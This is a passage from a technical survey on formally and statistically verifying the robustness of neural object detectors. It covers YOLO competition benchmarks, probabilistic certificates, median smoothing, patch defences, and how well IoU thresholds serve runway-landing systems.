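The 2025 competition had another YOLO benchmark, named after the traffic-sign dataset CCTSDB. Both tools with a listed result, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, solved all 39 queries, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. The perturbations have only two free parameters, so splitting on the inputs is practical even though the network has about 100,000 parameters.

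A much larger benchmark, from the company Collins Aerospace, uses a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. The input count matches a 640 × 640 colour image, which suggests a full-size detector. The same two tools found counterexamples for all six queries. These results show that verifiers can refute a property at this scale, but include no proofs. Kaulen and colleagues had not received descriptions of either benchmark, so their report does not explain what the counterexamples mean for the detections.

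The 2026 competition used all three benchmarks again, with the same number of queries. Ladner and colleagues list the YOLOv2 benchmark in the regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants, but another table in their report still places it in the extended track. α,β-CROWN placed first overall and Vibecheck second. A team at Stony Brook University built the Vibecheck verifier in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

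IoUCert's YOLOv2 experiments used the competition's network, so they show how much the results depend on what is being verified. At a brightness change of 0.3, IoUCert found 22 of 50 images non-robust, while the competition tools found no counterexamples. IoUCert's query changed only brightness, but it required the detector to return a box in the right place. The competition allowed independent noise on every pixel and accepted a box of any shape from the chosen anchors. Its benchmark description does not state the size of the noise. The images and time limits also differed, so the rates of 85% in the competition and 56% in IoUCert can't show which verifier is better, or whether this detector is more robust to noise than to brightness changes.

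## Statistical guarantees for full-size detectors

IoUCert's largest input images measure 128 × 128 pixels. Many YOLO models used in practice take 640 × 640 images, which have 25 times as many pixels. Two methods can handle detectors of that size because they provide different guarantees from IoUCert's. One allows a small probability of failure under random noise. The other, median smoothing, covers every perturbation up to a given size, but its certificate applies to a modified detector.

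### A guarantee about random noise

Liu, Chi and colleagues verify that an object does not disappear, meaning that the detector's final list always contains a box with the right class and enough overlap. They do not try to prove this for every image in the perturbation set. Instead, they choose a probability distribution over the set, usually uniform noise on each pixel value, and aim to show that

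P(the detector finds the object in x) ≥ 1 − α, with confidence at least 1 − β.

Here α is the permitted failure probability, not the brightness change of earlier examples. The guarantee includes a confidence level because the verifier relies on random samples, which may be unrepresentative. If β is 0.02 and the detector fails more often than α allows, the verifier will wrongly certify it in at most 2% of runs.

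The guarantee covers one object at a time. If an image contains five objects and each has a 98% guarantee, the probability that the detector finds all five could be as low as 90%.

### Estimating the output ranges

The verifier first runs the network on 30,000 random images from the perturbation set and records how far each output moves from its value on the clean image. It then runs it on 5,000 new images and finds the smallest factor by which it must stretch all these ranges to contain the new outputs as well.

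Suppose a box has a width of 60 pixels and a confidence of 0.8 on the clean image. In the first batch, the width changes by at most 2 pixels and the confidence by at most 0.05. In the second batch, the width changes by 2.2 pixels on one image, which is 1.1 times the earlier maximum, and no output exceeds its earlier maximum by a larger factor. Both maxima are therefore multiplied by 1.1, so the final ranges are 60 ± 2.2 pixels for the width and 0.8 ± 0.055 for the confidence.

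The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of outputs, because each image in the second batch yields a single number, the largest stretch that any output requires. If more than 1% of all possible images needed a larger stretch than the one found, the chance that 5,000 random images would include none of them would be below 0.99^5,000, which is less than 10⁻²¹. By contrast, Liu, Chi and colleagues calculate that an older sampling method would need over 11 million samples to bound the overlap separately for each of a YOLO model's 25,200 boxes.

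The verifier then applies the NMS check described earlier to every combination of outputs within the ranges. This step involves no sampling.

### Removing outputs that the network does not produce

The ranges bound each output separately, so they allow combinations that the network may never produce. If the NMS check fails at some combination y, the verifier estimates the distance from y to the nearest real output. Using the nearest sampled output would overestimate this distance, because a network has so many outputs that even two real output vectors usually lie far apart.

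Liu, Chi and colleagues correct for this by measuring the distances between real outputs. For each of 3,000 reference outputs, they find the distance B to the nearest of 10 other samples and the distance A to the farthest, and they write C for the largest value of B/(A − B). They then measure A and B from y, using 2,000 new samples, and estimate the distance as

max(0, (B − C(A − B)) / (1 + 2C)).

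For example, if C is 0.25 and y has B = 5 and A = 13, the estimate is (5 − 2)/1.5 = 2. The verifier removes everything within a distance of 2 of y and repeats the NMS check. If y had B = 2 and A = 10, it would be no farther from the samples than real outputs can be, so the estimate would be zero and the verifier would remove nothing.

A removed region may still contain a few real outputs, so each round of refinement weakens the guarantee. After T rounds, a "Safe" verdict means that

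P(the detector finds the object in x) > 1 − (1 + T)α,

with confidence at least 1 − (1 + T)β − 0.00009T for the sample sizes above. With one round and α = β = 0.0099, this gives a success probability of 98% with 98% confidence. The procedure uses 37,000 samples in total, since it can reuse earlier ones to calculate C.

"Unsafe" is a much weaker verdict than NONROBUST, because the verifier also returns "unsafe" when it runs out of refinement rounds without finding an image on which the detector fails.

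### Results on YOLO models

Liu, Chi and colleagues tested eight models from the YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 families on 100 images, containing 527 objects, from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. Each pixel value could change by up to 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two grey levels. Reported verification times range from 43 to 147 seconds on a server with eight graphics cards.

To check the certificates, they ran each detector on a million further random images per object. The table shows results for four of the models at an overlap threshold of 0.5. "Robust" here apparently means the detector found the object every time. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

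| Model | Largest change | Robust objects, of 527 | Share of robust objects certified | Certified objects missed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1/255 | 374 | 95.7% | 2 of 360 |
| YOLOv3 | 2/255 | 365 | 85.8% | 0 of 313 |
| YOLOv5x | 1/255 | 387 | 94.8% | 1 of 368 |
| YOLOv5x | 2/255 | 372 | 90.6% | 1 of 338 |
| YOLOv8x | 1/255 | 385 | 95.1% | 0 of 366 |
| YOLOv8x | 2/255 | 370 | 89.7% | 1 of 333 |
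| YOLO11x | 1/255 | 390 | 94.9% | 4 of 374 |
| YOLO11x | 2/255 | 379 | 85.2% | 2 of 325 |

The other objects probably include some that the detector misses even in the clean image, because the total is the same for every model.

Across all eight models and both noise sizes, the detector missed about 32 of roughly 5,500 certified objects at least once. These misses are consistent with the certificates, which allow failures on up to 2% of random images.

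The method also worked on 40 images from the researchers' own autonomous vehicles, with smaller noise. The test for false appearances used only 10 images. None of the certificates in either test was wrong.

### A simpler test with the same guarantee

A much simpler test can establish the same 98% guarantee. It runs the whole detector, including NMS, on 194 random images. If the detector's true success probability were below 98%, the chance of it finding the object in all 194 images would be less than 0.98^194, or about 2%. So if the detector finds the object every time, its success probability is at least 98%, with 98% confidence. If it succeeded on all 37,000 images, the same reasoning would limit its failure probability to about 0.01%.

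The longer procedure is more cautious because it rejects a detection if any combination of outputs within the estimated ranges would lose the object, even if the object was detected in every sampled image. This probably helps explain why so few certified objects disappeared in the million-image test. But the theorem does not account for the extra caution, and its stated guarantee is weaker than the one from simply observing 37,000 successes.

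### When an adversary chooses the image

A failure probability measures how often a detector fails on randomly drawn images. Suppose the brightness shift is drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the detector loses the runway only when the shift is above 0.097. It fails on 1.5% of images, so it satisfies a 98% guarantee. But an adversary who controls the brightness can choose a shift of 0.098 and make the detector fail every time.

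With independent noise on every pixel, the difference can be far greater. A 640 × 640 colour image has 1,228,800 values. Suppose each value has a direction, up or down, that makes the object harder to detect. Suppose also that the detector loses the object if the changes in these directions, minus those in the opposite directions, add up to 1% of the largest possible total. An adversary can achieve this by changing only 12,288 of the values, or one in a hundred, by the full permitted amount, which is a single grey level if the limit is 1/255. Under uniform random noise, changes in the two directions nearly cancel, and the probability of reaching 1% is below 10⁻²⁶, so a million random tests would almost certainly find no failure.

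Liu, Chi and colleagues say they are concerned with realistic perturbations such as sensor noise, not adversarial attacks. They argue that robustness with high probability is acceptable in practice, and that requiring complete robustness often makes a network much less accurate. Even without an adversary, whether a 2% failure rate is acceptable depends on the system. A camera that records 30 frames per second could lose an object in 36 frames a minute, on average, without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if the noise follows the chosen distribution, so a certificate for uniform pixel noise does not cover a change in brightness or a smear on the lens.

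They compare their IoU bounds with a gradient attack, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce the overlap. For YOLO11x at 1/255, the bound and the IoU under attack differ by 0.49 on average, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. This average ignores the sign of each difference, so by itself it could reflect either loose bounds or an attack that pushed the IoU well below them. The second is quite plausible for a bound based on random samples.

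### Are the certificates unsound?

Brückner and colleagues write that this verifier "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". The passage gives no example of a false certificate.

The criticism is correct if a certificate is supposed to cover every image in the perturbation set. The million-image test found failures for about 32 certified objects, which a sound verifier of that property would never have certified. But Liu, Chi and colleagues claim only that failures are rare under a stated distribution, and their results do not show that any such claim is false.

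The words "even for small models" are harder to justify, because Liu, Chi and colleagues describe a separate version for small networks that replaces the sampled distance in the refinement step with a lower bound from a relaxation of the network. They used it on the small runway network mentioned earlier and describe that verification as sound.

They in turn object that existing deterministic methods cover only simplified detectors and leave out NMS. IoUCert has since answered part of this objection by verifying an SSD with 11.3 million parameters, but the objection about NMS still holds because IoUCert checks only the highest-scoring box. Users therefore have to choose between a proof that covers every image but only a smaller detector's highest-scoring box, and a statistical claim about the full output of a large detector.

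### Median smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. Although the noise is random, the method can protect against an adversary. For classifiers, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes how a clear majority among the answers gives a guarantee for every perturbation up to a certain size.

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to detectors. Its smoothed detector makes 2,000 copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise to each, removes most of that noise with a second network, and runs an ordinary detector on the results. It then takes the median of each box coordinate separately across the copies.

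The guarantee covers perturbations whose ℓ2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, is below some radius r. Chiang and colleagues use r = 0.36, which allows an attacker to change about 8,400 values by one grey level, or a single value by about 92 levels. Changing every value in a 640 × 640 image by one grey level has an ℓ2 size of 4.35, far outside this radius.

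The certificate depends on how percentiles move when the image changes. Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. For every perturbation smaller than r, the median on the perturbed image lies between two percentiles measured on the original image:

the Φ(−r/σ) percentile ≤ new median ≤ the Φ(r/σ) percentile.

Chiang and colleagues set σ to 0.25, so r/σ is 1.44 and the limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose the detector places a box's right edge at or below 204 in 92.5% of noisy copies. An attack shifts the centre of the Gaussian noise by less than 1.44 standard deviations, which cannot reduce that probability to below 50% for any detector. The median right edge on the attacked image therefore cannot exceed 204. The same argument gives the lower limit.

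A mean would give much weaker bounds, because a few extreme predictions can change it a lot. If an edge can lie anywhere from 0 to 640 and its mean is 320, the corresponding guarantee only keeps the mean between 48 and 592, even if the detector predicts exactly 320 for every noisy copy.

Chiang and colleagues take the lower and upper limits for each of a box's four edges and check the 16 boxes these limits form for the lowest IoU. Cohen and colleagues later used the same check in VerifIoU. Chiang and colleagues treat the class label as a fifth coordinate and certify it only if its lower and upper limits are equal.

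The method also has to match boxes between noisy copies. If the detector finds an extra dog near the top of one copy, every later box may move down the list, and the median would mix coordinates from different objects. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping boxes by label and by position on a 3 × 3 grid, then sorting each group by location. They fill missing entries with infinity, so an object that vanishes from too many copies gets no certificate.

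### What the smoothed certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed detector. The original detector, run alone, is unprotected and may still fail on an attacked image. *Position* (2025) makes the same distinction for classifiers. Median smoothing requires running the detector 2,000 times per image, whereas the method of Liu, Chi and colleagues leaves the original detector unchanged and needs samples only during verification.

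Sampling introduces some uncertainty here too, because the verifier must estimate the percentiles. Chiang and colleagues widen the limits so that each holds with 99.999% confidence. If the limits are correct, they hold for every image within the radius, so an adversary cannot exploit this uncertainty by choosing a particular image. However, the limits apply to the exact median, which a deployed detector can only estimate from a finite number of copies.

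The protection substantially reduces accuracy. Chiang and colleagues measured average precision on 5,000 COCO images. Certified average precision is a lower bound on average precision under any attack within the radius.

| Base detector | Original precision | Smoothed precision | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

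An actual attack reduced the smoothed YOLOv3 detector's recall, the share of objects it finds, by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably quite loose. The attack may also have been weak, since it estimated each adjustment from just five noisy copies.

Liu, Chi and colleagues argue that smoothing can require an impractical number of samples. In their example, the radius is six times the standard deviation of the noise, so the verifier has to estimate probabilities of about one in a billion, which takes about 3.9 billion samples. More noise reduces the number of samples needed but makes the detector less accurate.

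### Work since 2025

Some recent work applies smoothing to other outputs. Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic BIQA*, use median smoothing to protect image-quality scores. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides possible outputs into regions and bounds the probability of landing in each one. This could suit detectors, since a predicted box may jump between two neighbouring objects from one noisy copy of the image to the next.

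In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) instead limit how strongly an SSD's layers can react to a change in the image. Combined with training on attacked images, this raised mean average precision by up to 15 points under attacks not used in training. They leave the part of the network that predicts box positions unconstrained and offer no certificates. They describe certified defences for detection as still at an early stage, and name IoU, NMS and box-position prediction as the main obstacles.

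### Adversarial patches

Certified defences against adversarial patches use a looser definition of a detection. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) requires a box of the right class that covers more than a fraction T of the true box. Unlike IoU, this measure does not penalise a box for being too large, so a box around the whole image would count as covering every object of its class. The definition suits the paper's method, which hides one part of the image at a time and runs the detector on the rest, where an object may be only partly visible. The paper reports certified recall, the share of objects that no patch in a specified set can hide. The earlier *DetectorGuard* (2021) reached about 60% certified recall for dogs when a patch of 32 × 32 pixels could be close to the animal but not on it. These certificates do not rule out extra boxes. They also hold only for the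 patches considered, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) criticises certified defences for depending on a preset patch size and number.

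## Whether an overlap threshold captures what the user needs

Most of the proofs described so far use an overlap threshold of 0.5, which Elboher and colleagues call a common assumption in object detection. A box that only just meets this threshold may or may not be usable, depending on what the system does with it. A loose box is probably good enough for a warning that a pedestrian is ahead. But a landing system that crops the image to the box can fail if the box misses even a thin strip of the runway.

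### Different errors with the same IoU

Suppose an object measures 10 × 10 pixels. A 5 × 10 box inside it has an IoU of 50/100 = 0.5, and a 10 × 20 box that contains it has an IoU of 100/200 = 0.5. The smaller box cuts off half of the object, while the larger one includes all of it and some background. An IoU of at least τ guarantees only that the box covers at least a fraction τ of the object.

The effect of an error on IoU also depends on the object's size in the image. A sideways shift of 2 pixels gives an IoU of 8/12, about 0.67, for a box 10 pixels wide, and 98/102, about 0.96, for a box 100 pixels wide. At a threshold of 0.5, the narrow box can shift by up to 3 pixels and the wide one by up to 33. The same threshold therefore allows a much smaller pixel shift for distant objects, which appear smaller in the image.

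Small objects also make high thresholds hard to use, because annotations are never perfect. If the annotated box is one pixel too far to the left, a detector that locates a 10-pixel-wide object perfectly gets an IoU of only 9/11, about 0.82.

### How the verdicts change with the threshold

Elboher and colleagues repeated their traffic-sign test, which covers 100 images, at three thresholds.

| Overlap threshold | Counterexamples at noise of 0.01 | Proofs at noise of 0.0001 |
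|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 84 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 55 |

This detector looks very robust at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it fails on most of the images at the larger noise size. Part of the difference is probably due to ordinary inaccuracy, as with the runway detector, because with a mean IoU of 0.73, many clean predictions must be close to 0.7 or below it. Even with noise of 0.0001, about a fortieth of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, 45 images can no longer be certified when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

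A method that bounds the IoU can give results for many thresholds at once. A lower bound of 0.64 proves the overlap condition for every threshold up to 0.64, and an image with an IoU of 0.45 refutes it for every threshold above 0.45. IoUCert stops splitting once it has proved the chosen threshold, so its final bound may be well below the true minimum. Brückner and colleagues vary the perturbation size but not the overlap threshold in their main results, so a user who needs an IoU of 0.8 can't tell from those results how many images would still pass.

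### A runway box that feeds a second network

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) describe a landing system with three stages. A detector finds the runway, and the system crops the image to the predicted box. A second network finds features in the crop, such as the runway's four corners. The system then uses the corners' known positions on the ground to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

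The crop has to contain the whole runway but also be small, because resizing a large crop makes the corner positions less accurate. Zouzou and colleagues note that the position estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible. A predicted box can have a high IoU and still cut off corners. Suppose the true box is 60 pixels wide and 30 high, with the near end of the runway along its bottom edge. If the predicted box is correct except that its bottom edge is one pixel too high, its IoU is 29/30, about 0.97, but the crop has lost both near corners.

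Zouzou and colleagues therefore call a detection robust only if

IoU(b, g) ≥ t and IoA(b, g) = 1,

where IoA, "intersection over area", is the shared area divided by the area of the true box. An IoA of 1 means that the predicted box contains the true one. IoA doesn't penalise oversized boxes, so the IoU condition is still necessary. For a box that contains the runway, it has a simple meaning: at t = 0.5, the crop is at most twice as large as the true box. "Robust" here describes a single prediction and does not involve perturbations.

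Zouzou and colleagues tested two full-size detectors on LARD images, with and without enlarging every predicted box by a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of its size. They chose the margins by conformal prediction, which measures a detector's errors on calibration images and makes the margins large enough to cover a chosen share of those errors, here 70%.

| Detector | Average precision, IoU only | Average precision, containment also required | Boxes that contain the runway |
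|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.9% | 0.8% | not reported |
| YOLOv5, fixed margins | 92.7% | 56.9% | 77.1% |
| YOLOv5, percentage margins | 96.2% | 55.8% | 75.9% |
| YOLOv6 | 98.1% | 1.3% | not reported |
| YOLOv6, fixed margins | 95.1% | 55.8% | 75.7% |
| YOLOv6, percentage margins | 96.7% | 52.7% | 73.9% |

Although average precision falls from 96.9% to 0.8%, an estimated 9% of the original YOLOv5 boxes contain the runway. Average precision counts both false detections and missed objects, and a box that cuts off the runway counts as both. If a share p of the boxes is acceptable, and the detector's scores don't indicate which ones, average precision is roughly p². For the enlarged versions, p is 77.1%, which gives 59.4%, close to the reported 56.9%. The 9% estimate for the original boxes is the square root of 0.8%.

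A figure near 9% is unsurprising. Training pulls each predicted edge towards the true one, so an edge is about as likely to fall inside the true box as outside it. If the four edges were independent, all four would fall outside in one case in 16, or about 6%. Many of the other boxes miss only a little of the runway. When Zouzou and colleagues averaged over IoA requirements from 0.8 to 1, YOLOv5 scored 46.9%.

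Fixed margins cause a problem for distant runways. For YOLOv5, they add about 21 pixels to the width of each box and 14 to its height. Even a perfect prediction has an IoU below 0.5 after the margins are added if the original box is a square less than 42 pixels wide. This may be why the fixed margins reduce ordinary average precision more than the percentage margins do.

The conformal guarantee is also much weaker than a proof. It holds only on average, for images that resemble the calibration set. A 70% chance that the box contains the whole runway is too low for a landing system, and requiring a higher probability makes the boxes larger.

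### Proving that the crop contains the runway

Containment is easier to verify than IoU. Write z₀ to z₃ for the left, top, right and bottom edges of the predicted box, g₀ to g₃ for those of the true box, and m for a margin that the system adds on each side before cropping. The crop contains the runway on every image in the perturbation set if

z₀ − m ≤ g₀, z₁ − m ≤ g₁, z₂ + m ≥ g₂ and z₃ + m ≥ g₃

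hold throughout the set. These conditions are linear in the edges, with no products or division. For SSD and YOLO models, the rightmost possible left edge is the largest centre coordinate minus half the smallest width, and the bounds that IoUCert already computes include both numbers.

In the earlier example with a 10 × 10 true box, each predicted edge was within 1 pixel of the true one. Adding a 1-pixel margin to every side of the predicted box therefore guarantees that the crop contains the true box. The predicted box is at most 12 × 12, so the crop is at most 14 × 14 and its IoU with the true box is at least 100/196, or about 0.51. The crop meets both of Zouzou and colleagues' conditions at a threshold of 0.5.

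A certificate that gives only an IoU threshold also implies containment, but with a much larger margin. If the IoU is at least τ, the true box can extend beyond any side of the predicted box by at most (1/τ − 1) times the predicted width or height. Expanding the predicted box by that much on every side gives a crop that always contains the object.

| Proved IoU | Share of the object the box may cut off | Margin on each side | Area of the crop relative to the predicted box |
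|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 9.0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 67% | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 43% | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 25% | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 11% | 1.5 |

At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the system would have to crop an area nine times the size of the predicted box to be certain of including the whole runway, but the crop needs to be small. In the 10 × 10 example, the exact IoU bound was 0.64, which would require a margin of 5.6 pixels for a predicted box 10 pixels wide, although the edge ranges show that 1 pixel is enough. Developers who plan to crop the image should therefore keep the edge ranges as well as the IoU.

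### Which threshold at which distance

Cohen and colleagues applied VerifIoU to a series of images from one landing approach, with brightness changes of up to 0.002. Most of the low IoU bounds came from images taken far from the runway, including one with a guaranteed IoU of only 0.34. They describe this as instability of their small test network at long range, and suggest either adding a separate safety mechanism or training the network to be easier to certify.

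The bound of 0.34 does not prove that the detector fails, and the runway's size in the image could explain much of the pattern. If every edge of a square box can be off by 2 pixels, the guaranteed IoU is 0.92 for a box 100 pixels wide, 0.64 for one 20 pixels wide and 0.36 for one 10 pixels wide. A network whose predicted edges moved by the same number of pixels in every image would therefore still look unstable when the runway is far away.

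Cohen and colleagues leave open the distance at which the detection should be stable and the overlap threshold to use. If the second network can tolerate the same error in pixels at every distance, the threshold should rise as the aircraft approaches. In the 2-pixel example above, it would rise from 0.67 to 0.96.

An overlap threshold of 0.5 allows the predicted box to shift sideways by a third of the runway's width. For a runway 45 metres wide, that is 15 metres, whether the aircraft is five kilometres away or about to touch down. That error matters far more just before touchdown, so a threshold of 0.5 may be unnecessarily strict at long range and far too lenient at short range.

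### Combining proofs about the two networks

Cohen and colleagues also consider how to verify the detector and the corner-finding stage together. They combine their own results for the detector with those of Kouvaros and colleagues for a network that locates points on a runway. For each type of change, they treat the smaller of the two tolerated perturbations as the tolerance of the whole system. The table shows some of the results.

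| Change | Share of cases proved | Detector | Point-finding network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Brightness | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Brightness | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Contrast | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

They call this combination naive, and it is not valid as a proof. The minimum would be correct if the crop always stayed the same, because resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones and so doesn't increase the noise. But the detector's box can move when the image changes, and the crop moves with it. With a threshold of 0.5, the crop around a runway 60 pixels wide may shift by up to 20 pixels. Even a one-pixel shift can change some pixel values by 1, which is 100 million times the noise that the point-finding network tolerates, so the proof for that network does not cover such an input.

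The percentages for the individual stages don't determine the percentage for the whole system either. If each stage is robust on 80% of a set of images, the whole system may be robust on only 60% of them, because the two stages may fail on different images.

A valid proof has to cover every crop that the detector could produce. Write B for a set containing every box that the detector might return on X, and N₂ for the second network. The condition is:

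for every x in X and every b in B, the corners that N₂ finds in crop(x, b) are accurate enough after conversion to full-image coordinates.

The conversion matters because the correct corner positions within the crop change whenever the crop moves.

Moving the crop is a translation, and changing its size is a scaling. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, verify networks against both by bounding each pixel's value with piecewise linear functions. For a landing system, the verifier would have to cover the noise or brightness change at the same time. It would also need a small set B. The set of all boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 is very large, so the ranges the verifier computed for the edges are again a better starting point than the threshold.

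Rounding the crop could make the problem finite. Suppose the system moves each edge of the crop outwards to the nearest multiple of 16 pixels. If the verifier proves that each predicted edge varies by less than 16 pixels, each edge of the crop has at most two possible positions, so there are at most 16 possible crops. The verifier can then check the second network on each crop with an ordinary perturbation set. The crops would be slightly larger than necessary, which matters most for distant runways.

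### Starting from the permitted position error

A more direct approach is to decide how accurate the position estimate must be and derive limits on the network's errors from that. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) does this for a network that locates 23 points on a parked aeroplane. A separate calculation uses those points to estimate the aeroplane's position and orientation relative to the camera. Luo and Liu allow errors of up to 10° in each rotation, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third, then use a linear approximation to convert these tolerances into joint limits on the errors of all 23 points.

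Joint limits are less restrictive than separate limits on each point. Suppose a system uses the gap between two runway corners to estimate its distance from the runway, and the gap may be wrong by at most 3 pixels. With separate limits, each corner may be off by only 1.5 pixels, in case the errors are in opposite directions. But if both corners are off by 3 pixels to the right, the gap doesn't change. A joint limit on the difference between the two errors permits this, and a second limit on their average can control the sideways error.

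The network produces a heatmap for each point and selects the pixel with the highest value. Luo and Liu's verifier bounds the heatmaps, then uses an optimisation program to search within the bounds for heatmaps whose selected pixels violate the joint limits. If there are none, the network is robust. Otherwise the result is unknown, because the network may never produce the heatmaps that the program found. Before searching, the verifier discards pixels that can't have the highest value, much as IoUCert discards boxes. In one setting this reduces the number of binary variables from about 94,000 to about 53.

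The results below are for gradually blending an object such as a person or vehicle into the image, without covering the aeroplane. Each row includes only images for which the prediction on the original image meets the tolerance.

| Tolerance | Proved with joint limits | Proved point by point | No failure in 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 199 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Half | 196 of 198 | 0 of 198 | 198 of 198 |
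| One fifth | 136 of 190 | 0 of 190 | 190 of 190 |
| One tenth | 10 of 97 | 0 of 97 | 86 of 97 |

At half the tolerance, the point-by-point method proved none of the cases and the joint method proved nearly all of them, so the choice of output property can affect the result more than the network's behaviour does. The joint method did worse when objects could cover part of the aeroplane, proving 65 of 126 cases at full tolerance with four such objects.

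These proofs concern the points in the image. The conclusion about position also depends on the linear approximation, which introduces some error. A tolerance of 4 metres sideways and 20 metres in depth would need justification before anyone used it for landing.

Neither Zouzou and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues give a regulatory basis for an IoU threshold of 0.5. Zouzou and colleagues say that statistical guarantees can help satisfy "regulatory demands" on AI in aerospace, but cite no specific rule. Cohen and colleagues hope that formal methods will contribute to certification, but leave defining the properties the system should have to future work. The developers of a landing system would have to derive a threshold from the position error that the system can tolerate at each stage of the approach.

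### The case for IoU

IoU remains useful because a verifier needs only the predicted box and the annotated one, which are available for any detection dataset. Luo and Liu's limits also require the camera's geometry and the position of every point on the aeroplane. A company that supplies a detector may not know how its customers will use the boxes.

IoU also doesn't change when the whole image and its boxes are resized, so researchers can apply the same threshold to a 64 × 64 model and a 640 × 640 one, whereas a 2-pixel tolerance would be much looser for the smaller model. Ordinary detection benchmarks use IoU too, so a user can compare a detector's proved robustness with its accuracy on clean images.

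A certificate at a high threshold can serve several purposes. An IoU of 0.9 guarantees that the box covers at least 90% of the object, and that enlarging the box's area by 50% gives a crop containing the whole object. But it is hard to find a detector that is both accurate enough and small enough to verify. Elboher and colleagues' runway detector is small enough but too inaccurate. Zouzou and colleagues' YOLOv5 has an average precision of 97% on synthetic runway images, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, but its input is far larger than any that IoUCert has handled.
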